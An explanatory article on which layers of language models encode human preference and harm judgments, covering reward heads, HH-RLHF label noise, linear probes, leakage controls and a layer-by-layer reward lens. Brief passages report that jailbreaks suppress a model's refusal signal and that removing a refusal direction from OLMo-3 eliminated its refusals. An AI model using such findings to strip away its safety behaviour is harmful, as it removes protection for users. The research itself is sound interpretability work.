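# Where language models represent preference and safety judgments, and what this means for reward models

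## Layers, preference data and reward heads

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers turn this network into a chat assistant partly by using human judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a single score that predicts those choices. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score.

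Most reward models are language models with a small scoring part on top of the last layer. The last layer may not be the best place to look for information about what people prefer or what is harmful. Testing this requires knowing how a language model stores information as it works and what human preference data contain.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers in the transformer, the standard design. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information into each token's vector from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector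 on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive rather than overwriting it.

The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. The running sum that carries it from the first layer to the last is the residual stream:

hidden state after layer L = token embedding + outputs of layers 1 to L

A token's embedding is its initial vector. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole text.

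Although each layer adds its output to the hidden state, an early hidden state may not approximate the final one in the same coordinates. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, explains why. If a researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state after layer 10, the final hidden state does not simply shift by v, because every later layer computes its own output from the altered state through non-linear functions. Additive edits often work well in practice, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

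Models also differ in their number of layers. Layer 16 is halfway through the open reward models discussed most often below, which have 32 layers, but only a sixth of the way through GPT-3, which has 96. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes positions comparable across models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare several architectures on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping and ranking texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. These results are a good reason to doubt the last layer as a default, but none of the tasks involved predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

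### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model converts the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into a probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

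Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become more probable. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, write out the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the human choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Two equal scores would give 0.69. How hard a pair pushes on the two scores equals one minus the probability the model gave to the human choice, which is 0.27 if people chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. Here, a wrong label on a pair the model already ranks correctly would push almost three times as hard as the right label, so label quality matters more than one might expect.

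### The reward head

The part of a reward model that produces the score is the reward head. In its standard form, which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, takes as the starting point for a toolkit for studying reward models, it is a single linear function:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state of the last token after the last layer, and w is a learned vector of the same length (4,096 numbers in one widely used 8-billion-parameter model). The term w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. The head replaces the part of the model that predicts the next token from the final hidden state.

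One reason to score an answer at its last token is that no earlier token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the scores of standard reward models are largely incoherent at intermediate tokens and become meaningful only near the end of the answer. Some of this probably comes from training, because the usual loss uses only the score at the last token.

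There is no comparable argument for using the last layer. The last token has a hidden state of the same length after every layer, so one could fit a vector w to any of them. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) describe the direct use of the final hidden state as "following the convention established by OpenAI's GPT" for classifying text. They tried three ways of transforming the hidden state before it reaches the head, and a small extra network worked best, but all three used the last layer's hidden state.

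The convention is still sensible in ordinary practice, because developers usually train the whole network along with the head, which lets the last layers adapt to scoring. The last layers can't adapt in a frozen network, where only w and b change. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović expect the hidden states of a model without reward training to be suboptimal for computing rewards. So a middle layer that beats the last layer in a frozen model may not do so in a fully trained reward model.

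### The HH-RLHF dataset

Much of the research on this subject uses HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. The data comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which paid crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpful half, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* answer, so that they could draw out as much of it as possible. In this half, the dataset labels the answer they did not pick as "chosen".

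The data has two parts, and helpful conversations make up about 73% of it. The public version has 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing.

Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, and did not filter them by label quality. When Anthropic researchers later labeled a sample of about 320 test pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers also did little fact-checking, and often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

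In a more recent audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a language model re-judged the labels and also found errors, in about 15% of randomly drawn training pairs and 18% of random test pairs. Three open-weight models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the test set, which happens to match the rate of disagreement among people in 2022. The 15% and 18% figures are uncertain because, when Song and colleagues added judges from two other companies, any two of the three agreed on only 60–68% of the pairs they reviewed. They differed mostly because some judges had a stricter standard for calling a label wrong.

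Noise of this size can make a method look less accurate than it is. If a share ε of the test labels is flipped at random, a method with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. With ε at 0.15, a method with a true accuracy of 80% scores 71%, and a true gap of 5 points between two layers shrinks to 3.5. This formula is only a guide, because real label errors are unlikely to be random; tired workers and confusing answers presumably produce patterns. Still, it suggests that an accuracy in the sixties on HH-RLHF is better than it looks.

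### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. A researcher runs labeled examples through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, fits the classifier to predict the labels, and measures its accuracy on examples not used in training. Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under the name "linear classifier probes" and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. They worked with image classifiers. In one of these, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

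Language models need not show the same steady climb. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same labels that the network was trained to predict, and that training directly pushes the last layer to make those labels easy to separate. An ordinary language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require the difference between a good answer and a bad one to be clearest in the last layer.

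Nor does a rising curve mean that deeper layers contain more information about the input. Taken over all tokens together, they cannot, because each layer computes its output only from what the layer before passed on. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of raw computer code: the code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could recognize the lion in time to run. Probes measure how accessible information is to a linear classifier. (A single token's hidden state can gain information with depth, since attention brings it in from other tokens.)

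For preference pairs, a linear probe is nearly the same as a reward head. A probe that compares two answers computes w·(h_A − h_B), which equals w·h_A − w·h_B. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) points out that this amounts to scoring each answer separately and subtracting. Fitting such a probe with the Bradley-Terry loss at layer 12 of a frozen model therefore produces a small reward head for that layer.

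### Preference, harm and refusal

A probe's results depend on its training labels, and researchers often conflate four kinds: which answer people prefer, whether an answer is harmful, whether a request is harmful, and whether the model will refuse.

Even in data collected for safety, the preferred answer can be harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reviewed the chosen answers in about 4,200 conversations from the harmless half of HH-RLHF. They judged 43.7% of these answers harmful, chosen only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a usable answer, and 11.8% were what one would want from a safe assistant. A probe that predicts these labels well may therefore have learned to pick the less harmful of two bad answers, or an unusable one. "Preferred" also means different things in the helpful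 and harmless halves. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other.

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same request, so the request's harmfulness does not distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. Information about the request's harmfulness is also available before the model writes anything, whereas an answer can be judged only after it is written.

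Language models do not refuse every harmful request, and they refuse some harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions inside the model for harm and for refusal. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal remains.

Probes can also predict a model's own choices between tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks, recorded which one it carried out, and used the choices to give every task a score. A linear probe predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. The model's choices need not match what people would rate highly, and they shift with the role the model plays. By default, the probe rated harmless tasks above harmful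 ones, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona.

### What "represented at layer L" can mean

Even with the label fixed, the claim that a model represents preference at some layer can mean three things. The information may be decodable, meaning that a probe trained on that layer can recover the label. It may already be aligned with the final reward head, meaning that the reward model's last-layer w separates chosen from rejected answers when applied unchanged to the earlier layer. Or the model may causally use the information, meaning that altering it at that layer changes the model's output.

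A toy model shows how these can differ. Its hidden states have three numbers, and its final head is w = (0, 0, 1), so only the third number counts toward the score. At layer 10, the chosen answer's hidden state is (1, 1, 0) and the rejected answer's is (−1, −1, 0). A later layer adds the first number to the third, but no later layer uses the second.

Preference is decodable at layer 10, where a probe separates the two answers perfectly, but it is not yet aligned with the final head, which gives both answers 0 at that layer. Changing the first number of the chosen answer from 1 to −1 changes its final score from 1 to −1, while changing the second number has no effect. A probe could rely on either number, so its accuracy would not show which one the model uses.

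Real models show similar gaps. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25% to zero, but a probe for moral content still reached 100% accuracy. In two reward models, Nadaf found that the layer parts whose outputs point most strongly along w are not reliably the ones that change the score most when replaced.

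Studies that seem to disagree about location have often run different tests. For example, Gilg and colleagues' probe for Gemma's task preferences generalized best at layer 32, but adding the probe's direction to the same model's hidden states changed its choices most at layer 23.

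## Probing each layer for human preference

Testing whether preference can be decoded at a layer takes much less compute than testing whether the model uses it there. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) extracted hidden states for up to 500 preference pairs and fit a linear probe to them in under a minute on one GPU. But the test is easy to get wrong. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Jan Kirin retracts an earlier probe accuracy of 84.5% on HH-RLHF and corrects it to 61.5% for the same model and dataset.

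### From two answers to a layer curve

The researcher first joins the prompt to each of the two answers and runs the resulting texts separately through the frozen model, saving the hidden states after every layer. Because the model is frozen, the result describes what it already represents, not what further training could add. Running the texts separately keeps information about one answer out of the other's hidden states.

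The probe needs one vector per answer. The natural choice is the last token's hidden state, which a reward head also uses, and the main alternative is the average over the answer's tokens. Galatolo and Beloucif tried both, as well as keeping only the token with the largest activations, and the choice made no difference to accuracy. When they included the prompt in the average, chosen and rejected answers no longer formed distinguishable groups, presumably because a long prompt shared by both answers outweighs the part where they differ.

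The next step is to subtract one vector from the other:

Δ = h_chosen − h_rejected

Both hidden states contain a lot of information unrelated to which answer is better, such as the prompt's topic and language, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

Every difference now has the form "chosen minus rejected", so every example has the label 1. A classifier with a constant term could reach 100% by always answering 1. The usual remedy is to add a mirrored example, −Δ, with the label 0. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and no constant term, the two examples have the same loss:

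loss for Δ with label 1 = −log σ(w·Δ)

loss for −Δ with label 0 = −log(1 − σ(−w·Δ)) = −log σ(w·Δ)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, so mirroring adds no information about preference and only pushes the probe's constant to zero. Kirin gets the same effect by leaving the constant out, which is simpler and safer.

The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of w. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of entries, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate a few hundred pairs perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers choose the penalty's strength on a validation set. They should also run the fit to convergence. An outside reviewer found that three of Kirin's four probe fits had stopped at an iteration limit, which made their results depend on the number of processor threads.

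Finally, the researcher repeats the fit at every layer and plots accuracy on held-out pairs against relative depth. To report the best layer's accuracy, the researcher should pick that layer on validation pairs and measure it on others, because the highest of 30 noisy accuracies is partly luck. When no pairs can be spared for validation, Galatolo and Beloucif recommend the layers between half and two thirds of the way through the model.

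### A worked example

Suppose that the hidden states at some layer have only two entries, and that there are two training pairs:

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Δ | Mirrored example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

No linear classifier can sort these four answers into chosen and rejected one at a time, because the rejected answer (4, 2) lies exactly halfway between the two chosen ones. The two differences are easy to classify, because any w that points roughly toward their sum, (3, 1), gives both a positive score.

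Fitting the two differences with a penalty of half the squared length of w gives w ≈ (0.71, 0.24). Both pairs then score 1.18, so the human choice gets a probability of 0.76 in each. Without the penalty there would be no best w, because making it longer would always lower the loss further.

Three held-out pairs with differences (1, −1), (2, 1) and (−1, 2) score 0.47, 1.65 and −0.24. The probe gets the first two right and the last one wrong, so its held-out accuracy at this layer is 67%. The next layer has different hidden states, so it gets its own w.

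With real hidden states, training on differences matters less than this example suggests. Kirin also trained a probe to label single answers as chosen or rejected, then used its scores to rank the two answers in each pair. It ranked 60.8% of pairs correctly, against 61.5% for the probe trained on differences, a gap within the margin of error. When labeling one answer at a time, the single-answer probe was right only 54.9% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif, who train their probes on single answers throughout, found a similar drop of 5 to 15 points. Accuracies from different studies are therefore comparable only if both measure accuracy on pairs or both measure it on single answers.

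### Controls

The mirrored examples led to Kirin's retracted figure of 84.5%. The first version of the study made two rows from each pair, Δ and −Δ, then split the rows randomly between training and test sets, so the test set contained exact negatives of training rows. A probe that has fitted Δ automatically gets −Δ right, so the test partly measured how well the probe had memorized its training pairs.

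A similar leak pushed the single-answer probe's accuracy far below chance, because 74% of test answers had their partner in the training set. Partners share a conversation but have opposite labels, so the probe used the conversation to give the test answer its partner's label. Kirin originally took the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between answers, but has since withdrawn that argument.

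| Measurement on HH-RLHF | First version | Corrected | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5% | 61.5% | Mirrored rows in both training and test sets |
| Linear probe on single answers | 21.75% | 54.9% | Partner answers in both training and test sets |
| Nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred answer always first in testing |

Splitting the data by pair before making rows prevents both leaks. If a dataset has several pairs for one prompt, splitting by prompt is better, since the same answer may appear in more than one pair.

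The nonlinear evaluator is a small network that takes the two answers in a fixed order, and it had learned to favor whichever came first. In a rerun, its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred answer came first and 19.2% when it came second. Kirin now scores each pair in both orders and averages the results. A linear probe without a constant term cannot have this bias, because swapping the answers exactly reverses its score.

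Shuffled labels can catch leaks of this kind. The researcher swaps "chosen" and "rejected" at random in half of the pairs and repeats the whole procedure, which should bring held-out accuracy down to 50%. If the swap comes before the mirroring, a leaky split will still produce a high accuracy, which reveals the leak. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels of individual rows after mirroring, a row and its negative no longer have matching labels, and the leak stays hidden.

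Shuffling labels cannot show that a probe detects preference rather than a shortcut. Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels in their plots of chosen and rejected answers, saw the two groups merge, and concluded that the original separation reflected genuine preference. But random labels would also erase a separation that came entirely from chosen answers being longer.

The probe should also be compared with a rule that always picks the longer answer, which is 51.8% accurate on Kirin's held-out HH-RLHF pairs. A regression on the differences in length and in the size of the hidden states reaches 52.9%, and the probe is 8.6 points more accurate than that. This rules out the simplest shortcuts as explanations for the probe's accuracy, but as Kirin notes, only a test on pairs of matched length would show how much the probe relies on length in subtler ways.

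Galatolo and Beloucif give no length-only baseline, and their error analysis suggests that they need one. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, their probes failed mostly on pairs of responses with similar lengths. They argue that preferences are most subjective in such pairs, but a probe that relied on length would also tend to fail on them.

Cutting long texts to a fixed size can make a probe look less accurate than it is. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final answer, but Kirin's second version kept only the first 384 tokens of each. After this cut, 649 of the 8,000 held-out pairs were identical, though only 34 of those pairs had identical full texts. Their differences were exactly zero, and the scoring rule counted each one as an error, which lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 56.5% for a probe on four sets of hidden states. Keeping the end of the text and counting ties as half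 correct fixes this.

The error bars should reflect the number of test pairs. At an accuracy of 61.5%, the 95% interval is about ±1 point with 8,000 pairs and about ±4 points with 500. A comparison of two layers should resample the test pairs many times and recompute the difference in accuracy each time. Both layers are tested on the same pairs and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the interval for the difference is narrower than two separate error bars would suggest.

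### Where accuracy peaks

Galatolo and Beloucif probed small models from three open families, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They used the preference datasets HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and Nectar and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI models. They plot accuracy by layer only for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on Nectar. Accuracy rises steeply through the early layers, peaks around layer 15 of 28 (relative depth 0.54), and then levels off or falls slightly. The fall is weak evidence that the last layer is worse, since the uncertainty on these accuracies is 2.5 to 4 points. Galatolo and Beloucif report that layers between half and two thirds of the way through the model come close to peak accuracy in every family and dataset they examined.

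The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of model:

| Dataset | Before chat and preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 75–79% | 76–80% |
| UltraFeedback | 60–63% | 60–63% |
| HH-RLHF | 58–62% | 58–61% |

The two columns are similar, so whatever the probe detects is already present in a model that has only learned to predict text. Memorized labels are unlikely to explain this, because the probe scored 78.3% on Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar came out.

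This does not hold for every population. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped answer pairs from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, by the annotators' age and location. The average hidden states of chosen and rejected answers were clearly different in the pretrained model, but much closer or nearly the same after preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif infer that standard training can erase preferences that differ from those it teaches.

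They also argue, mistakenly, that 60% on HH-RLHF is close to the ceiling because people agree with each other on only about 63% of its pairs. Two noisy judges agree with each other less often than a perfect predictor agrees with either of them. If each judge independently picks the better answer with probability p, the two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For agreement of 63%, p is about 0.75, so a predictor that always picked the better answer would match about 75% of the labels. A linear probe at 60% therefore misses a good deal of what can be predicted. On the same data, a small nonlinear network that uses Kirin's hidden states to score each answer separately reaches 64.9%, and Kirin's first version cited 72–75% for reward models.

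The Nectar results show more directly that a probe's accuracy is a lower bound on what a model's hidden states contain. Galatolo and Beloucif used the same 500 labels to fine-tune the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as a classifier, and it reached 85.5% accuracy, ten percentage points above the linear probe. The probe did slightly better on the other two datasets.

Still, a probe can detect information that is missing from a model's answers. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked the same small Qwen model which answer was better, it performed at chance on all three datasets. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, also found that linear probes on a model acting as a judge gave more accurate verdicts than its written answers or its output probabilities. Larger models close this gap on some data. When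 asked directly, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the preferred answer in 90% of Nectar pairs, but it was still at chance on HH-RLHF.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, probed three chat models before and after six kinds of preference training. They followed the difference-and-mirror procedure with 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs per model and five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. The table shows two of the six kinds of training: DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, and KTO, which trains on single answers marked as good or bad. Relative depths use the models' published layer counts of 36, 28 and 36.

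| Model | Before: accuracy, layer (relative depth) | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6%, 19 (0.53) | 76.7%, 18 (0.50) | 92.2%, 22 (0.61) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4%, 11 (0.39) | 80.3%, 13 (0.46) | 95.8%, 24 (0.86) |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0%, 24 (0.67) | 84.7%, 20 (0.56) | 97.0%, 25 (0.69) |

Before the added training, the peaks lie between 0.39 and 0.67, which is consistent with a middle-layer peak. Training can move them far, as KTO did in Llama. Higher probe accuracy did not mean a better assistant. DPO made preference harder to decode in Llama, yet the model's average score on a standard conversation benchmark rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45.

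These accuracies are hard to reconcile with the others. On the same dataset, Galatolo and Beloucif's probes of Llama-3.2-3B reached 60–62%, more than 20 points lower. Some of the gap could come from different versions of the data and the model, or from a larger training set. But Sinha and colleagues do not state that they kept each mirrored pair within one fold. If they split pairs across folds, information from the test data would leak into training, and a leak of that kind inflated Kirin's accuracy by 23 points. It could also change which layers have the highest accuracy, because accuracy would then partly reflect how easily the probe can memorize pairs at each layer.

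Another problem with the jump after KTO is that the probe's data changed along with the model. Sinha and colleagues drew each method's probe data from the version of UltraFeedback made for that method, and the KTO version consists of single labeled answers rather than pairs. The gain after GRPO, another of the six methods, is better supported. GRPO and PPO used the same version of the data, and in Llama the probe reached 94.6% after GRPO and 84.7% after PPO.

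Kirin's study has the strictest controls but cannot show at which layer accuracy peaks. Its model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same stack of 48 layers four times for each token, and Kirin recorded hidden states only at the end of each pass. The probe on the last pass reached 61.5%, and adding the other three passes did not improve accuracy. Kirin also tested whether reading the two answers together is more accurate than scoring each separately, as a reward model does. A network that saw both answers at once was 0.7 points more accurate, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so any advantage is small.

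### Separation that grows with depth

A result from January 2026 seems to contradict a peak in the middle layers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of two answers were more similar on average when the answers had the same preference label than when they had different labels, and that this gap widened steadily toward the last layers. They concluded that deep layers capture human preference effectively, and built a reward model on that basis.

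Their measure can change from one layer to another even when a probe's accuracy does not. Suppose that at one layer every chosen answer has the hidden state (10, 1) and every rejected answer has (10, −1). The cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, is 1 for answers with the same label and 0.98 for answers with different labels. At a later layer the hidden states are (10, 5) and (10, −5), and the similarity across labels is 0.60. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.40, but a linear probe can separate the labels perfectly at both layers.

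Similarity depends on every direction in the hidden state, with larger components counting for more, whereas a probe can use a small but reliable difference and ignore the rest. A widening gap therefore suggests that the difference between the two groups makes up a larger share of the hidden state in deeper layers, though it may not be easier for a probe to detect there. The gap also doesn't show that this difference is preference, because length or style could produce it too if they differ between chosen and rejected answers.

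Galatolo and Beloucif's results show that high separation doesn't guarantee high accuracy. They measured the distance between the average chosen and average rejected hidden states, relative to the spread within each group, and found it was at least 2.6 in every setting. If each group were normally distributed along a single axis, a separation of that size would let a simple threshold classify about 90% of answers correctly, but their HH-RLHF probes reached about 60%.

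The result of Huang and colleagues is compatible with a peak in the middle layers, but they did not test for one. Fitting probes to the same hidden states at each layer would show whether their models have such a peak. Their finding could still be useful in practice, because a method with little training data, or one without a trained probe, may do better at layers where the difference is large.

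### The model's own choices

The clearest curve of probe performance across layers comes from a different target, the model's own choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful prompts. They trained linear probes to predict how strongly the model favors each task, using 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to set its regularization penalty and 1,000 to test it. The probes take as input the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the user's message, before the model writes anything.

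Probes were fitted at 20 of the 62 layers in Gemma-3-27B. At layer 2, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's preferences was already about 0.6. It rose smoothly, stayed near 0.83 from layer 26 to layer 35 (relative depth 0.42 to 0.56), and then declined slowly. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the best layer was much later, at a relative depth of 0.79.

A correlation of 0.6 at layer 2 probably reflects the content of the task more than any evaluation of it. For example, Gemma avoids harmful requests, so a probe can do fairly well by recognizing them. To test how well a probe could do from content alone, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better than this baseline, by a wider margin on topics absent from training. The baseline would be worth adding to studies of human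 preference to test whether a probe detects anything beyond the general content of the answers.

Probes at different layers fell into two loose groups according to the directions they read, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. Directions in the late group had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with each other and were nearly at right angles to those in the early group. From layer 26 on, a probe fitted at one layer also predicted preferences well when applied unchanged to the hidden states of another. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late halves of the network. These results concern transfer between layers, not to new datasets. They suggest that a head that works at layer 50 may fail at layer 10, even though one newly fitted there would succeed.

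Even a single layer can contain more than one direction that predicts preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at layer 32 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted the model's preferences almost as well as the original on topics included in training, but its accuracy collapsed on topics left out of training. Accuracy on held-out examples from the training topics therefore barely distinguishes the two probes, even though only the original generalizes to new topics.

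Probes can also read the preference in late layers that have stopped mattering for the choice. Gilg and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the user's message from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order, and pasted it into the original run. Doing this at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time. At layer 35 the effect was almost gone, though probes could still read the preference there and in every later layer tested.

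## Testing which layers a preference score depends on

Two methods can show which layers a reward model's score depends on, which probes cannot do. One splits the score into the amounts that each layer adds. The other replaces part of the computation and measures how the score changes. The two methods often identify different layers as important.

### One term for every block

The last token's final hidden state is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block in each layer:

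h_final = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention_L + MLP_L

Because the reward head is linear, w can multiply each term separately:

r = w·embedding + w·attention₁ + w·MLP₁ + … + w·attention_L + w·MLP_L + b

Every block now has a signed contribution in the same units as the reward. Nadaf built the reward-lens toolkit on this identity, which gives 64 block terms in a 32-layer model. For a preference pair, one subtracts the rejected answer's terms from the chosen answer's, which removes b and, if both answers end with the same token, the embedding term.

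Adding up the terms only as far as layer k gives the reward lens, which is the final head applied unchanged to an earlier layer:

lens after layer k = w·h_k + b

Here h_k is the last token's hidden state after layer k. The gap at layer k is the difference between the two answers' lens values. Nadaf summarizes each pair by the relative depth at which the gap first has the same sign as the final gap and is at least half as large.

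Reward models based on Llama normalize the final hidden state before applying the head, dividing it by the typical size of its entries, which differs from one answer to another. The decomposition is exact only if every term is divided by the same number as the whole state. Nadaf's lens skips normalization at intermediate layers, and Nadaf reports that this barely changes the half-gap depths. Anyone writing their own version should check that the terms and b add up to the model's actual reward.

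### A three-layer example

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and the final head is w = (1, 2). For each block, the table gives the difference between its outputs for the chosen and rejected answers.

| Block | Difference in output | Contribution to the gap | Total difference so far | Gap in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | (2, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) | 0 |
| Layer 1 MLP | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, −1) | 1 |
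| Layer 2 attention | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, −1) | 2 |
| Layer 2 MLP | (0, 0) | 0 | (4, −1) | 2 |
| Layer 3 attention | (0, 1) | 2 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Layer 3 MLP | (−2, 4) | 6 | (2, 4) | 10 |

The contributions add up to the final gap of 10, and the last MLP supplies 6 of these points. The gap passes 5 only in layer 3, so, measured with the lens, the preference appears at the very end of the model.

But the two answers already differ clearly after layer 1, by (3, −1). This difference is almost at right angles to w, so the final head gives it a score of only 1. If other pairs differ similarly, a probe with weights (3, −1) will separate chosen from rejected answers after layer 1, with a gap of 10.

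### Where the gap appears in two reward models

Nadaf applied the lens to two open reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the standard head with a single w. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores each answer on 19 objectives, and a small gating network weights the objectives based on the prompt. Nadaf tested each model on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the mean half-gap depth, its standard deviation across pairs, and the mean size of the final gap in each model's own units.

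| Type of pair | Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the gap doesn't reach half its full size until around layer 29, for both helpfulness and safety. Nadaf interprets this as a sign that the model assembles a single preference mechanism near its output. That may be right, but the lens measures every kind of pair along the same direction, w. If the last few layers align many kinds of information with w, helpfulness and safety will both appear late, even if the model computes them separately and much earlier.

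ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths are harder to interpret. Nadaf attributes them to the 19 objectives and the gate. But the toolkit reads ArmoRM along the average of the 19 objectives' directions and ignores the gate, so these depths do not describe the score that ArmoRM outputs. The size of the gaps may also affect the depths, because when the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in a middle layer is enough to pass half of it. The four ArmoRM depths fall in the same order as the four gaps, from safety (0.78, with a gap of 0.10) down to correctness (0.64, with a gap of 0.02). Repeating the analysis on pairs with large gaps would show whether ArmoRM's preferences really form earlier.

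The largest block contributions also tend to come from the end of the network. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it made the top ten nearly as often. ArmoRM's largest contributors were more spread out across layers. For safety, for example, an MLP at a relative depth of 0.41 made the top ten in 139 pairs.

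Skywork's top ten blocks were nearly the same for all four types of pair. The overlap between lists (shared blocks divided by all blocks on either list) was 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. A block contains thousands of neurons, so this overlap doesn't show that helpfulness and safety share neurons.

### Why a probe can succeed where the lens shows little

A gap can appear at 0.90 of the depth even though probes predict human preferences best near the middle, because the lens uses one fixed direction at every layer, while a probe learns a new direction for each. In the example above, the right direction was (3, −1) after layer 1 and (1, 2) after layer 3.

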